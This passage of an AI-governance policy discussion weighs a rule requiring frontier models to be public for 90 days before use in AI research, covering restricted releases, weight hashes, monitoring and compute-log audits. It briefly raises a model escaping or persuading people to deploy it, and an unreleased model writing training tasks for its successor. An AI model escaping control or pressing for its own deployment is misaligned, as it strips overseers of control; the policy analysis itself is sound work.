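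A company could comply with a public-first rule without releasing a model, as long as that model did no AI research. It might work on mathematics or medicine while researchers used released models to build the next one. That would be reasonable for the loyal Heron that strangers can trick. If a developer can't control a model, not training it is safer. The AI Futures note makes a similar point, because such a model, once it exists, might escape or persuade people to deploy it. Lifland and AdamYedidia would both rather halt frontier progress than regulate its speed this way.

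### Would a weakened public version count?

Patel would accept the public release of a restricted version. For example, Anthropic could use Mythos for research only if Fable, the same model with extra safeguards, had also been available to the public. But a company that wanted to hide a strong model could release a heavily restricted version and still comply. Some people who want to keep frontier models internal would still give outsiders access to the models' abilities through narrower products, such as tools for science or mathematics.

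| What the public gets | What outsiders could learn | Should it start the 90 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Heron with filters on weapons and hacking | Most of its abilities and habits | Yes |
| The same, but it also refuses frontier AI research | Most of them, except how it behaves as a researcher | Yes, if outside evaluators test its research behaviour |
| A smaller model trained on Heron's answers | Little about Heron's goals or its best work | No |
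| Separate products for mathematics or science | What it can do in those fields | No |
| Heron at a price that almost nobody can pay | Very little | No |

A workable dividing line is whether the public and the researchers use the same weights, which an auditor could check using the hashes in annawang's testing-first proposal. Requiring an exact match would stop researchers from using a version without safety training, which is probably good. But each week's improved checkpoint would also need its own 90 days in public, so researchers would always be working with weights at least three months old. Allowing small differences, as annawang's proposal does, would avoid this delay.

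Identical weights don't guarantee identical behaviour. For example, OpenAI's production software and instructions seemed to make a model much less likely to attack infrastructure. If the public uses Heron with such protections and researchers use it without them, the public period tests a much tamer system than the one researchers use. The law could address this by requiring at least as much monitoring and isolation for research use as for the public version, plus locks on training tasks and grades.

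Anyone can check when a model was released, but an auditor would need the company's records to confirm that researchers had waited. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all the work their chips do, with details such as the user, model and type of job. They suggest that the same system could verify that companies had waited before using a model for research, and think that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. That would be enough to show whether most research used released models, but much less reliable for catching a few days in which an unreleased Heron wrote training tasks for its successor.
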